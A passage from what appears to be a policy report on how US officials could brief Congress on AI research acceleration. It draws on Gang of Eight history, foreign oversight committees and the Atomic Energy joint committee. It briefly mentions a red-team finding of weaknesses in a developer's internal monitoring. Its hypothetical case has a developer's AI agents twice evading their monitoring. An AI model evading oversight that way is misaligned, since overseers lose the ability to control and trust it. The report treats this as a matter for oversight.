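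The case for restricted notice was stronger for the CIA's interrogation programme than for the surveillance programme, because a covert-action document Bush signed in September 2001 had authorised the CIA to capture and detain terrorists. But that document did not mention interrogation, and the CIA did not follow the Gang of Eight rule. It gave its early briefings to four committee leaders, sometimes with a few aides. Officials call this group the Gang of Four, and the Congressional Research Service found that neither the statute nor the committees' rules appear to provide for it. By February 2003, three of the first four legislators briefed on interrogation (Pelosi, Graham and Richard Shelby) had left their posts. Harman, Rockefeller and Roberts replaced them and had to learn about the programme from the beginning.

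### The secret the eight never heard and the one they kept

On 23 June 2009 Panetta learned of a CIA plan, begun after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to send small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders. He cancelled it and told both intelligence committees the next day. The agency had told no legislators about the plan for nearly eight years, reportedly on Cheney's instructions.

Former officials said there had been nothing to report because the plan had never become operational. Dennis Blair, then the Director of National Intelligence, thought the CIA had broken no law but favoured telling Congress in such cases. The statute partly supports the committees' complaint, since the general duty to report covers significant *anticipated* activities. Nobody outside the agency found out about the plan, so legislators could not question it. The episode helped produce the stricter rules of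 2010.

The raid that killed Osama bin Laden on 2 May 2011 is the usual example of a restricted briefing that succeeded. The CIA had found a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the previous summer, and told a small number of congressional leaders over the following months. In December 2010 it asked Congress to let it move tens of millions of dollars within its budget to watch the compound. The leaders who knew had a concrete decision to make, agreed with the purpose and kept the secret for about five months, until President Obama announced the result.

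Robert Gates, the defence secretary, complained that officials in the Situation Room had agreed on the Sunday of the raid that killed bin Laden to release no operational details, and that the agreement had collapsed by Monday. The details came from the executive. The restriction ended with the raid because there was no longer an operation to protect.

Later presidents did not always follow the precedent. In October 2019, President Trump did not tell Pelosi, by then the Speaker, before the raid that killed the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. He said he feared leaks. He did tell Russia beforehand that American aircraft would be flying over the area.

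### Uses outside covert action

Officials have also briefed the Gang of Eight, or a group much like it, on intelligence about other countries. These briefings more closely resemble one on AI acceleration, because the legislators received an assessment rather than a plan of action.

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that American intelligence agencies believed was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. The Bush administration gave the details only to a few congressional leaders, fearing that publicity would push Syria to retaliate. Congress was meanwhile considering a nuclear agreement with North Korea. That October Pete Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, co-wrote a newspaper article complaining that officials were privately giving reporters their version while refusing to inform most of Congress. The administration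 did not brief the full committees until April 2008, more than seven months after the attack. Until then, most members had debated policy toward North Korea without knowing that American intelligence agencies believed it had helped Syria build a reactor.

Between 11 August and 6 September 2016, the CIA's director, John Brennan, individually briefed each of the eight on Russia's attempt to interfere in the presidential election. The White House then asked congressional leaders for a joint warning to the states. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, reportedly doubted the intelligence and said he would treat a public accusation against Russia as partisan. On 22 September two of the eight, Dianne Feinstein and Adam Schiff, issued a statement saying that, based on briefings they had received, Russian intelligence was making a serious effort to influence the election. They had reportedly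 cleared the wording with the intelligence agencies. The administration publicly accused Russia two weeks later.

Feinstein and Schiff showed that briefed legislators can sometimes act, at least when they can state the conclusion without revealing the source. But after the same briefings, the eight members split along party lines over what to do.

The covert-action rule covers only one of the two main uses in 2026. Officials told the eight about the planned war with Iran before it began, while the full membership of both committees learned of the attack when the public did. The November briefing on the Nvidia suspicions concerned counterintelligence, which the rule does not cover.

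| Case | Did the secret hold? | Could the members act? | When did the full committees learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, 2001 | For four years | They could object, but without staff or lawyers | After nearly 55 months |
| CIA interrogation, 2002 | For less than two years | One objected formally, without effect | After four years |
| CIA plan against al-Qaeda, 2001 | For nearly eight years | No, because nobody told them | After nearly eight years |
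| Syrian reactor, 2007 | In part | They could complain in general terms | More than seven months after the attack |
| Bin Laden raid, 2011 | Until it was over | Some could approve or refuse money | When it was over |
| Russian interference, 2016 | In part | Two warned the public | Within two months, from public statements at the latest |
| War with Iran, February 2026 | As far as anyone knows | They could object, and some did in public | When it began |
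| Nvidia suspicion, 2026 | No, the press had it first | They could ask for more | Staff heard 15 days later |

None of the publicly known leaks in these cases came from one of the eight, which is some evidence that small groups of leaders keep secrets. It is weak evidence that they can supervise what they are told about, because in most of these cases the members could do little and the full committees learned too late to change the decision. The sample is also skewed, since it omits notifications that caused no argument and never leaked. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service could not establish how often presidents had used the rule, whether they had given the required reasons, or whether the eight had ever chosen to inform the full committees.

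### Whether a briefing binds its recipients to silence

Critics of the Gang of Eight argue that a restricted briefing can be worse than ineffective, because it can leave a legislator less able to oppose a policy than before. She may not take notes, ask a lawyer or discuss the subject with colleagues on her own committee, as Harman complained to Bush in January 2006. If the policy later becomes public, the president can say that she knew. Bush did this in 2005 by citing his dozen briefings, and Pelosi spent much of May 2009 explaining what she had heard in one meeting seven years earlier.

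Secrecy rules can also prevent a member from correcting a false statement. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew from classified briefings that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. His office had sent the question in advance. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden could not say publicly that this was wrong. The public found out three months later, when journalists reported on secret documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Wyden was on the full committee rather than in the Gang of Eight, so briefing more members does not remove this problem, although it gives a member colleagues to consult.

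Defenders reply that these members had more power than they used. Hoekstra said he had complained to Bush about a policy at least once and that Bush had changed it. The eight can urge the committees not to refill the CIA's contingency fund, which pays for the early stages of covert actions. Snider thought an administration would have to think carefully before overriding their objections. Members can also argue about policy in public without revealing intelligence. On 24 February 2026, after Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed the eight on Iran at the White House, Himes said he had "not heard articulated a single good reason" for starting a war at that moment. The New Civil Rights Movement's *Top Dems Sound Alarm After Intel Briefing* (2026) reports that Warner and Schumer also called on the administration to make its case to the public.

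In the Iran example, Himes could oppose a war without confirming anything secret because the American build-up was already public. Rockefeller could not criticise a surveillance programme without revealing that it existed. How much a briefing restricts what its recipients can say therefore depends mostly on how much the public already knows. The contingency fund is a weaker tool than it sounds, because the eight would have to explain to the committees why they wanted it cut.

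Bayh's original argument still has force, because the alternative to briefing the eight has often been briefing nobody. The CIA's plan against al-Qaeda went unquestioned for nearly eight years. Briefing the eight, even if they paid little attention, might have prompted somebody to ask whether the agency still needed it. Critics would answer that having the restricted option tempts presidents to use it when the law requires them to tell the full committees, as Bush did with surveillance. Both effects are probably real. The 2010 rules reduce that temptation for covert actions, because other committee members must now learn that something exists. If those rules had applied to the surveillance programme, the president would have had to renew his written reasons nine times before he told the full committees.

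### How the model fits AI acceleration

A covert action is something the US government does to influence events abroad while hiding its role, so a private company's forecast of its own AI acceleration is not one. If officials gave such a forecast only to the Gang of Eight, the safeguards Congress added in section 3093 would not apply. Officials would not have to give written reasons for restricting the briefing, the 180-day limit would never start, and the rest of the intelligence committees would have no right to learn that a briefing had happened.

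The law might apply if a president responded to a forecast by secretly ordering the sabotage of a rival's data centres. He would need a finding and could restrict notice of it to the eight. The forecast would matter to them as a reason for the operation, but the statute does not require the president to show them the evidence behind a finding. Either intelligence committee could request that evidence.

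Most of what security agencies do with AI falls under a different procedure, under which the full committees are informed. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* lists the kinds of non-covert activity that intelligence agencies should report, including new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier practice and significant activities that the president or the National Security Council specifically directs. The agencies should generally notify Congress in writing within 14 days of deciding that an activity is reportable. The NSA's use of a much more capable hacking model could easily qualify.

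The Gang of Eight rule suits an operation that ends, as the bin Laden raid did, but a forecast of AI progress has no end point and goes out of date quickly. If research is moving at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a 180-day restriction covers about a year of progress at the old pace. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the restriction covers 8 to 18 months. The group's membership also changes, since the parties will swap the chairs and minority posts on both intelligence committees in January 2027. Any new member would start with no background, as Harman and Rockefeller did in 2003.

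Rockefeller's complaint that he was not a technician also applies to AI research, though less than one might expect. A party leader can understand that models are improving twice as fast as before without a computer scientist's help, but she needs that help to judge whether the figure is right. A member without staff would have had little reason to ask how close to 2 Anthropic's public August figure, "less than a factor of 2", was.

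Restricted briefings on AI acceleration would have the advantage of reaching the people who decide what each chamber votes on. A Speaker or majority leader can bring forward a bill or a budget item without explaining every reason to colleagues, as congressional leaders did for the atomic bomb in 1944. If leaders today were privately warned that AI research had sped up sharply, they could move a vote from next year to next month, which a committee's junior members could not do.

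The risk of binding members to silence is unusual here because so much about acceleration is public. A leader who had read METR's report could quote its figures freely in a debate. After a classified briefing that confirmed or contradicted one of those figures, she would have to consider whether repeating it revealed something secret. Schumer has been one of the Senate's main public voices on AI and is likely to speak about it more as majority leader, so briefing him could limit what he says in public. Officials could largely avoid this problem by stating in writing which facts were already public and which were secret.

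Congress has also heard about AI models in classified sessions without using the Gang of Eight. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security staff, the kind of aides Rockefeller could not consult. Committee members separately watched demonstrations of models with their safeguards removed, according to News' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). August Pfluger, a Republican member, typed in questions for a short time and called what he saw "very scary". Within five days the press had reported the companies' briefings and the subjects they covered, but not the technical details.

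## Choosing whom to brief, in what detail and when

A developer's report on AI acceleration may contain both a harmless forecast and a dangerous technical detail. An official who treats it as a single document has to restrict all of it to protect the dangerous part. She can tell legislators much more if she splits the report and chooses recipients for each part.

### How to decide

The split follows the three kinds of information about AI acceleration: pace, methods and security failures. One event can produce more than one kind. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Legislators could benefit from knowing that he found them and whether Anthropic had fixed them, but a description of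 how he got past the monitoring would mostly help an attacker.

For each part, the official then asks what decision it bears on, who makes that decision, and when. A forecast of faster progress bears on agency budgets and on the deadlines in AI bills. Methods rarely bear on any vote. If she can't think of a relevant decision, she has little reason to brief anyone yet, but she should set a date to check again, because committees keep taking up new bills.

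She also needs to judge what harm would follow if a newspaper or a foreign intelligence service got the information, and how long the danger would last. The harm depends largely on how precise the information is. A rival would learn little from a statement that research is moving about twice as fast as last year, while a breakdown of a developer's computing power would reveal its strategy. Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing a large shift of computing towards internal research could push competitors to speed up their own. They propose that companies publish a general summary and give the details to regulators or independent evaluators. They do not propose giving legislators the details, but an official could divide a briefing to Congress in the same way.

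The smallest group able to use the information is one whose members have the power to make the decision and enough knowledge to judge what officials tell them. Small size alone is not enough, as Congress's early oversight of the CIA showed. Until the mid-1970s, a few committee chairs with hardly any staff did most of that oversight. Oleszek (2004), in *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function*, cites an account in which the agency's director satisfied one chairman over an afternoon bourbon and another over breakfast. A member of the House subcommittee responsible for the CIA said in 1963 that it met for two hours a year and accomplished virtually nothing. Senator Leverett Saltonstall said in 1956 that he would personally rather not have some of the information. Oleszek adds that later research suggests there was more oversight than these remarks imply.

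Finally, the official decides when to brief more people. She should set a date and list the events that would bring it forward, such as a relevant vote or the repair of a weakness. Those already briefed should be able to ask her to do so sooner and get a written answer. The R Street Institute's *Strengthening Congressional Oversight of the Intelligence Community* (2016), a think tank's reform proposal, cites news reports about House members who asked the Intelligence Committee for information on pending legislation. Some waited more than six weeks, and others got a refusal without learning how the committee had voted. The institute wanted the committee to explain publicly any request still unanswered after 45 days. Even 45 days is a long wait for a forecast of AI progress, which goes out of date quickly.

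### Comparing the possible recipients

Telling no legislators leaves every decision with the executive. That is reasonable for methods, which few legislators need to know, and for the first days of a security emergency.

Officials can reach the Gang of Eight within hours, and the party leaders among them can change what each chamber votes on. Members have mostly kept secrets well but have seldom been able to act on them. A briefing for the eight therefore works best as an early warning, followed soon by a fuller briefing for others.

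The two intelligence committees have about 40 members between them, plus staff with security clearances. They can question officials under oath, demand documents and amend the annual intelligence bill. If 500 insiders already know a secret, and everyone who knows it has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, telling 80 legislators and staff raises the yearly chance of a leak by less than five percentage points.

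The committees need technical staff to use a forecast properly. According to the R Street Institute, each senator on the Intelligence Committee could choose an aide to work for the committee in 2016, but their House counterparts could not. Eight of the House members asked for money that March so that one aide from each of their offices could get a clearance. Charnock and colleagues list what a technical aide might ask about first, including how the developer's internal models differ in ability from its released ones and what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

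A second problem is that other committees write much of the law on AI. House rules reserve seats on the Intelligence Committee for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Judiciary committees, but not the Energy and Commerce or Science committees. A forecast could therefore reach the intelligence committees but not the members drafting the bill it concerns. Officials can avoid this by also briefing the chair and senior minority member of whichever committee has the bill.

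A whole chamber can also meet in secret, as the House did for about an hour in March 2008 before voting on a surveillance bill. Officials should assume that anything they tell 435 people will soon be public, and present only a short summary. If the summary is harmless enough for that audience, they should consider publishing it instead. Publication lets voters judge how their representatives respond, and lets members quote the figures without wondering whether they are revealing a secret.

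| Recipient | Pace | Methods | Security failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legislators | Only for the few days officials need to check the figures | The usual choice | Only while officials contain an emergency |
| Gang of Eight | A warning by telephone if a vote is close | Nothing | A general account within 48 hours |
| Intelligence committees with technical staff | The full forecast, its data and its range of error within 14 days | Staff may read them at the agency to check a disputed claim | What happened and the repair plan within 30 days, with technical details only after the repair |
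| Closed session of a chamber | A one-page summary before a vote that it could change | Nothing | A general account before a vote on security rules |
| The public | A summary within 90 days | Nothing | A general account after the repair |

Most of these deadlines follow existing practice or proposals. The 48-hour and 14-day limits come from the rules for reporting military action and significant intelligence activities. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use changes significantly. The 30-day limit is a judgement intended to give officials a few weeks to watch an intruder.

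### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The intelligence committees have the largest role in the table, so it matters whether a small committee can keep technical secrets without becoming an ally of the people it oversees. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946–1977) kept secrets fairly well but grew very close to the agency it oversaw.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled atomic energy bills for both chambers. The Speaker appointed nine members from the House, and the Senate's president pro tempore appointed nine senators, with no more than five of each nine from the same party. The committee employed about 20 staff at a time when Congress limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. From 1954 it could classify its own documents.

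The committee often heard about decisions before they were final. From 1951, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit any plan to share secret atomic data with another country and wait 30 days, during which Congress could block it. The Supreme Court struck down vetoes of that kind in 1983. The 9/11 Commission later suggested the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, and a subsequent Congressional Research Service report, *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, says that the committee acted as a co-decision maker with the executive.

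Even so, the committee did not learn everything at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, said he did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. In the mid-1950s the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld some information because he also advised President Eisenhower in confidence. The committee's senators fought him over it, and he left in 1958.

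The committee's knowledge did not spread to the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington joined the committee in 1971, after the military had refused to tell a Foreign Relations subcommittee where American nuclear weapons were overseas. By then he had spent many years on the Armed Services Committee without learning how many there were. A well-informed select committee can therefore give officials a reason to tell other legislators nothing.

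Two security failures stand out in its record. The first came in November 1949, when one of its members, Senator Edwin Johnson, appeared on a television programme about whether the atomic programme was too secret. He revealed that the government was working on a much more powerful bomb, but not how to build one. His remarks made the secret debate over building a hydrogen bomb public, as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in Restricted Data's *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (2021). President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, according to Physics Today's *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues*, so the public had about two months to discuss a choice it would otherwise have heard about afterwards.

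The other failure involved technical secrets. William Borden, the committee's chief of staff, had commissioned a 91-page report on the hydrogen bomb to counter opponents of the weapon, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a summary of the report on a train. Physics Today's *PT archives revisited: Wheeler, Oppenheimer, and a fateful train ride* reports that Borden lost his job over the breach and came to believe, without evidence, that Oppenheimer and the Atomic Energy Commission were behind the loss. That November he wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The letter led to the hearing that ended Oppenheimer's security clearance.

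Wheeler was a scientist, not a legislator, but he had the document because the committee's staff wanted technical material for a policy argument. A committee that oversees AI could avoid this risk by having its staff read about a developer's methods at the agency and take no copies away.

Most members of the joint committee wanted more nuclear weapons and more nuclear power. They could keep their other committee assignments, so few left the committee. Craig Hosmer, a member, complained in 1960 that the line between the committee's decisions and the commission's was "shadowy and blurred". Symington was shocked by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear submarine programme. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the following year.

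The intelligence committees could drift the same way with AI, because the agencies they oversee want the best models and the developers want to sell them. Hearing regularly from outsiders would help. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed the risks, so its staff could tell a committee where they disagree with a company. The joint committee provides no evidence of how a shared committee would work when different parties control the House and Senate, because that never happened during its 30 years.

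### British, German and Canadian committees

Britain, Germany and Canada each have one small committee for intelligence. None was designed for AI, and the executive can withhold information from all three.

| Committee | Who chooses the members | What the executive may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | Each House of Parliament votes on people nominated by the prime minister, who first consults the opposition leader | Sensitive information, such as sources and operations, if a minister decides that national security requires it |
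| Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel | The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, elects them by a majority of all its members | Information whose release would endanger access to intelligence, other people's privacy or the government's core deliberations |
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | The government appoints them on the prime minister's recommendation, after consultation with other parties | Cabinet papers, the identities of sources, some active investigations, and operational secrets if a minister gives written reasons |

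Britain's committee has nine members from both Houses. In 2018 it abandoned an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it question most of the officers it wanted to hear from. The prime minister can also remove sensitive material from its reports and effectively controls when they appear. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019. He did not clear it before the December election, and Parliament did not get a new committee until the following July, when the report came out. A forecast of AI progress would be badly out of date after nine months.

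The German panel has stronger rights on paper. The government must tell it about especially important events without being asked, and the panel can inspect files and question intelligence staff. Since 2016 a permanent commissioner has investigated on its behalf. If the government refuses a request, it must give reasons, and the panel can take the dispute to the Federal Constitutional Court by a two-thirds vote, which the governing parties' members can usually block. The governing parties can also influence which opposition members hear secrets. In 2025 the Bundestag rejected the far-right AfD's candidates for the panel. The AfD was the largest opposition party, and the domestic intelligence service was investigating it.

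Canada's committee has up to 11 members, of whom no more than five can be governing-party members of the House of Commons. Members need security clearances and give up the parliamentary immunity that would otherwise protect them if they revealed a secret in debate. In June 2024 the committee reported that some parliamentarians had knowingly or half-knowingly helped foreign states interfere in Canadian politics, but the published version did not name them. Pierre Poilievre, the opposition leader, refused to get the clearance he needed to read the full report, saying it would stop him from speaking freely. A restricted briefing can therefore fail because a legislator is unwilling to accept the secrecy it requires.

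The Canadian committee may review any department's national security activities, so a developer's report to a civilian testing body could fall within its remit. The German panel oversees only the three federal intelligence services. Britain's committee concentrates on the intelligence agencies. It probably can't examine most of the AI Security Institute's work, because the institute belongs to the science ministry. Britain would have the same gap as the United States, where a developer's report to the Commerce Department's testing body does not automatically reach the intelligence committees.

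### A hypothetical case

In this hypothetical case, an American developer tells the NSA on 1 February 2027 that AI now does most of its research and that its rate of progress has doubled. The report contains a two-page forecast, a 40-page annex on training methods, and a note explaining that the developer's AI agents twice got around its monitoring through a weakness that engineers expect to fix by mid-March. The intelligence committees will vote on their annual bills in May, and the Senate Commerce Committee will vote in June on an AI bill that gives developers two years to comply.

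It is unclear from the forecast which earlier pace the developer is comparing itself with. If it means the 2024–2025 pace, it has only reached roughly the speed that METR measured at Anthropic, and by August it will make about a year's worth of progress at the 2024–2025 pace. If it means last year's pace, and that was already double the 2024–2025 pace, it is now moving four times as fast as in 2024 and 2025 and will make two years' worth of progress by the same measure.

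A technical aide could use the statement about AI's share of the research as a rough check on a claimed speed-up. If AI does 60 per cent of the work and its part takes no time, people still need as long as before for the other 40 per cent, so research can go at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as fast as it did without AI. A fourfold speed-up would require AI to do at least 75 per cent of the work. More computing power or extra experiments could speed up research beyond these limits, but an aide who saw a 60 per cent share reported alongside a fourfold speed-up would know to ask for an explanation.

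If officials tell no legislators, the NSA can start planning for better models and nothing leaks from Congress. In May the intelligence committees approve the agency's budget using an older forecast, and in June the Commerce Committee keeps the two-year deadline. The developer releases its new model in late July, and the report then becomes public. Members of both parties ask why they voted twice without it.

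If officials brief only the Gang of Eight, its members learn of the acceleration by 3 February. The Senate majority leader can move the AI bill from June to April but can't explain why to the Commerce Committee's chair, so she sees no reason to hurry or to change the two-year deadline. None of the eight asks which earlier pace the developer meant, because they have no technical staff in the room. The classified briefing also makes the majority leader more careful about what he says on AI in public.

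If officials brief the intelligence committees and invite the leaders of the Commerce Committee, about 80 people know by 15 February. Aides ask which earlier pace the developer meant and learn by early March that it was last year's. In April a newspaper reports that a developer expects much faster progress, and the developer's share price moves. The leak embarrasses the committees but does not help a rival copy anything. In May the committees pay for the NSA's computing one year at a time, because equipment bought now would soon be out of date. In June the Commerce Committee shortens the deadline to one year.

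If officials brief the Senate in a closed session in late April, every senator hears a one-page summary before the votes. At least one senator talks to a reporter, and newspapers print the main figure within days. The senators have learned what they need, but the figure has stayed secret only a few days longer than if officials had published it.

If the developer publishes a summary after 90 days, by 2 May, members can quote it in the debate on the AI bill. Rival companies may speed up their own research in response, and foreign governments will learn how fast the developer's research is moving, but not its methods. The intelligence committees still need the private forecast, because the summary gives a wide range and leaves out the developer's expectations for its next model.

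The procedure combines several of these routes. The Gang of Eight learns in general terms by 3 February that agents evaded the monitoring. The intelligence committees and the Commerce Committee's leaders get the full forecast by 15 February. The committees get an account of the monitoring failure by 3 March and the technical details after the repair. The methods annex stays at the NSA, where cleared aides can read it if they doubt the developer's figures. The public gets a summary of the pace by 2 May, in time for the June vote.

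The developer might object that it trusted the NSA, not Congress, and threaten to stop sharing forecasts. The NSA can reduce that risk by telling developers in advance who will see each part of a report. It can't remove the risk while reporting is voluntary, and some developers may send shorter reports.

### Signs of a failed briefing

During a briefing or soon after, a legislator can often tell from four common signs that officials have met the duty to inform her without giving her anything she can use.

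- Officials forbid notes and staff. A member who has to remember a range of estimates and a set of dates can't compare them with the next briefing. The R Street Institute proposed that members keep their notes in a secure place that the House controls, so that no agency or single committee could limit access to them.
- Officials show only favourable results. Members should ask which tests went badly, what the developer left out of its public report, and whether any outside evaluator disagreed. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily confirm a developer's report without access to its models, so a member should also ask who has had that access.
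- Officials tell only one party. Members of the other party then have good reason to distrust the information when they finally hear it, and the dispute shifts from the forecast to the briefing.
- Officials give no date for widening the group. Members can ask for one in writing, as Rockefeller put his objections to the surveillance programme in writing in 2003. If officials won't name a date, the letter at least records who asked and when.
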